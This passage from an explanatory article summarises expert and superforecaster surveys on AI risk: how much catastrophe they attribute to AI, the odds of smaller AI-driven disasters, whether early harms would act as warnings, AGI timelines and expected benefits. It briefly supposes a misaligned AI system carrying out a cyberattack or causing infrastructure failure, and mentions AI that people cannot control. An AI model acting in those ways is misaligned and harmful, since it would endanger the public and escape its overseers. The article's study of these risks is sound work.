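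Part of the disagreement over AI's share was about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Experts who gave a high share argued that AI is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so it is hard to imagine one that has nothing to do with AI. Those who gave a low share considered the other main dangers substantial on their own. For example, two experts could both expect a nuclear war that starts after an AI system misreads a radar signal, but only one of them might count it as AI risk. That difference would affect their estimates of AI risk and their rankings, whatever they believed about alignment.

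### Smaller harms and their causes

Experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about smaller disasters than the two groups had in 2022 about catastrophes. Asked for the chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, experts gave a median of 62%, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

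People can therefore expect serious harm from AI without expecting a catastrophe. Superforecasters gave the higher figure here, so a general reluctance to predict disasters cannot explain their answers.

Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Misalignment is not listed as a separate cause, but some forecasters may have had it in mind, since a misaligned system could cause an infrastructure failure or carry out a cyberattack.

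The ranking also covers events no deadlier than the crash of a small airliner. Someone could expect a software error to cause the first such event and still think misalignment is the only likely way for AI to kill 10% of humanity. The ranking therefore does not contradict the 2020 ranking by safety researchers, which covered only existential catastrophes.

Forecasts of smaller harms also depend heavily on which experts answer and how researchers word the question. Multiplying the LEAP experts' 62% by 25% gives about a 16% chance of an event of this size by 2031 from all AI causes combined. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study were much more worried. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they gave each of 18 risks, out of 24, more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Some of the difference may arise because the study's definition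 of catastrophic harm covered damage to democracy or privacy as well as deaths and financial losses.

Experts expected rapid progress to affect these other harms too, by different amounts. The median expert forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 would be $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, a much smaller proportional increase than for catastrophe. The median expert also gave about a 25% chance that, under rapid progress, at least two of eight large democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. This forecast covers authoritarian turns from any cause, but experts who gave high figures argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. These experts may consider political harm a more likely result of rapid progress than mass death.

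### Why a disaster might stop short of catastrophe

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because policy and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected that smaller disasters would come first and serve as warnings, leading governments to impose protective rules.

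A person who accepts this argument can give a high probability to a disaster that kills 50 people and a low probability to a catastrophe, partly because the disaster would help prevent the catastrophe. This is again a belief about how society will respond, one of the four areas of disagreement in the 2023 study. A person can hold it without any view on whether alignment is easy.

Other experts also expect an accident to prompt action. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* reports that more than 70% of respondents considered a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. These respondents may still expect an accident to lead only to weak rules.

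The argument also holds only if the warning comes early enough. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply only about a 31% chance of a major harm event by 2035, although those forecasts were not conditional on rapid progress. But the experts placed nine tenths of this century's catastrophic risk under rapid progress after 2030, which leaves some time for a warning.

Governments may also act before a major disaster. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasters who expected this early cited Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous abilities had arrived. Others thought such voluntary restraint would make government action less likely. Two days after the survey closed, the US government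 suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting an initial release because the company had already released the models, but it suggests that governments sometimes act before there are mass casualties.

### Experts and superforecasters on timelines

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI later than experts did. The panel's eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, found little sign of that difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

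| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if they do | 2050 | 2047 |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |

Superforecasters now expect both milestones slightly sooner than experts do. If the panel's superforecasters still give much lower probabilities of catastrophe than its experts, later timelines cannot explain the difference.

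Part of the 2022 gap between superforecasters and experts may have disappeared because the institute later surveyed different experts and defined advanced AI differently. Many of the 2022 tournament's experts specialised in AI risk or existential risk, whereas LEAP draws on economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The comparison therefore does not prove that superforecasters came to agree with the experts they had argued with.

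Better evidence of a real change comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in the first and eighth waves, about nine months apart. They estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap roughly halved. New AI systems and growing evidence of what they could do may have done more to bring the groups' views together in those months than discussion did in 2022 and 2023. However, people who agree about AI's importance may still disagree about its danger.

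### Forecasts since Wave 9

The tenth wave, from June 16 to July 7, 2026, used the same scenarios to ask about AI's benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast a US life expectancy in 2100 of 95 years under rapid progress and 85 under slow progress. So the experts think rapid progress would make both a catastrophe and large gains in health more likely. Someone who gives a high estimate of AI risk therefore need not be pessimistic about AI in general.

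Even under rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median expert also expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% a year in 2050. That is more than double the recent rate, but far below the growth of over 15% that the 2022 tournament used to define transformative AI.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses to the death of 10% of humanity. The systems estimate that the chance of AI killing about a billion people is below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These estimates are compatible with the LEAP experts' answers but don't independently confirm them, because the systems may have learned from published human forecasts.

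Harford notes that people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger risks. How much they can learn depends on which side of the dispute over warnings is right. Several small disasters in a decade could make a catastrophe less likely if they lead to effective rules, but would be a reason for alarm if they show that people cannot control AI.
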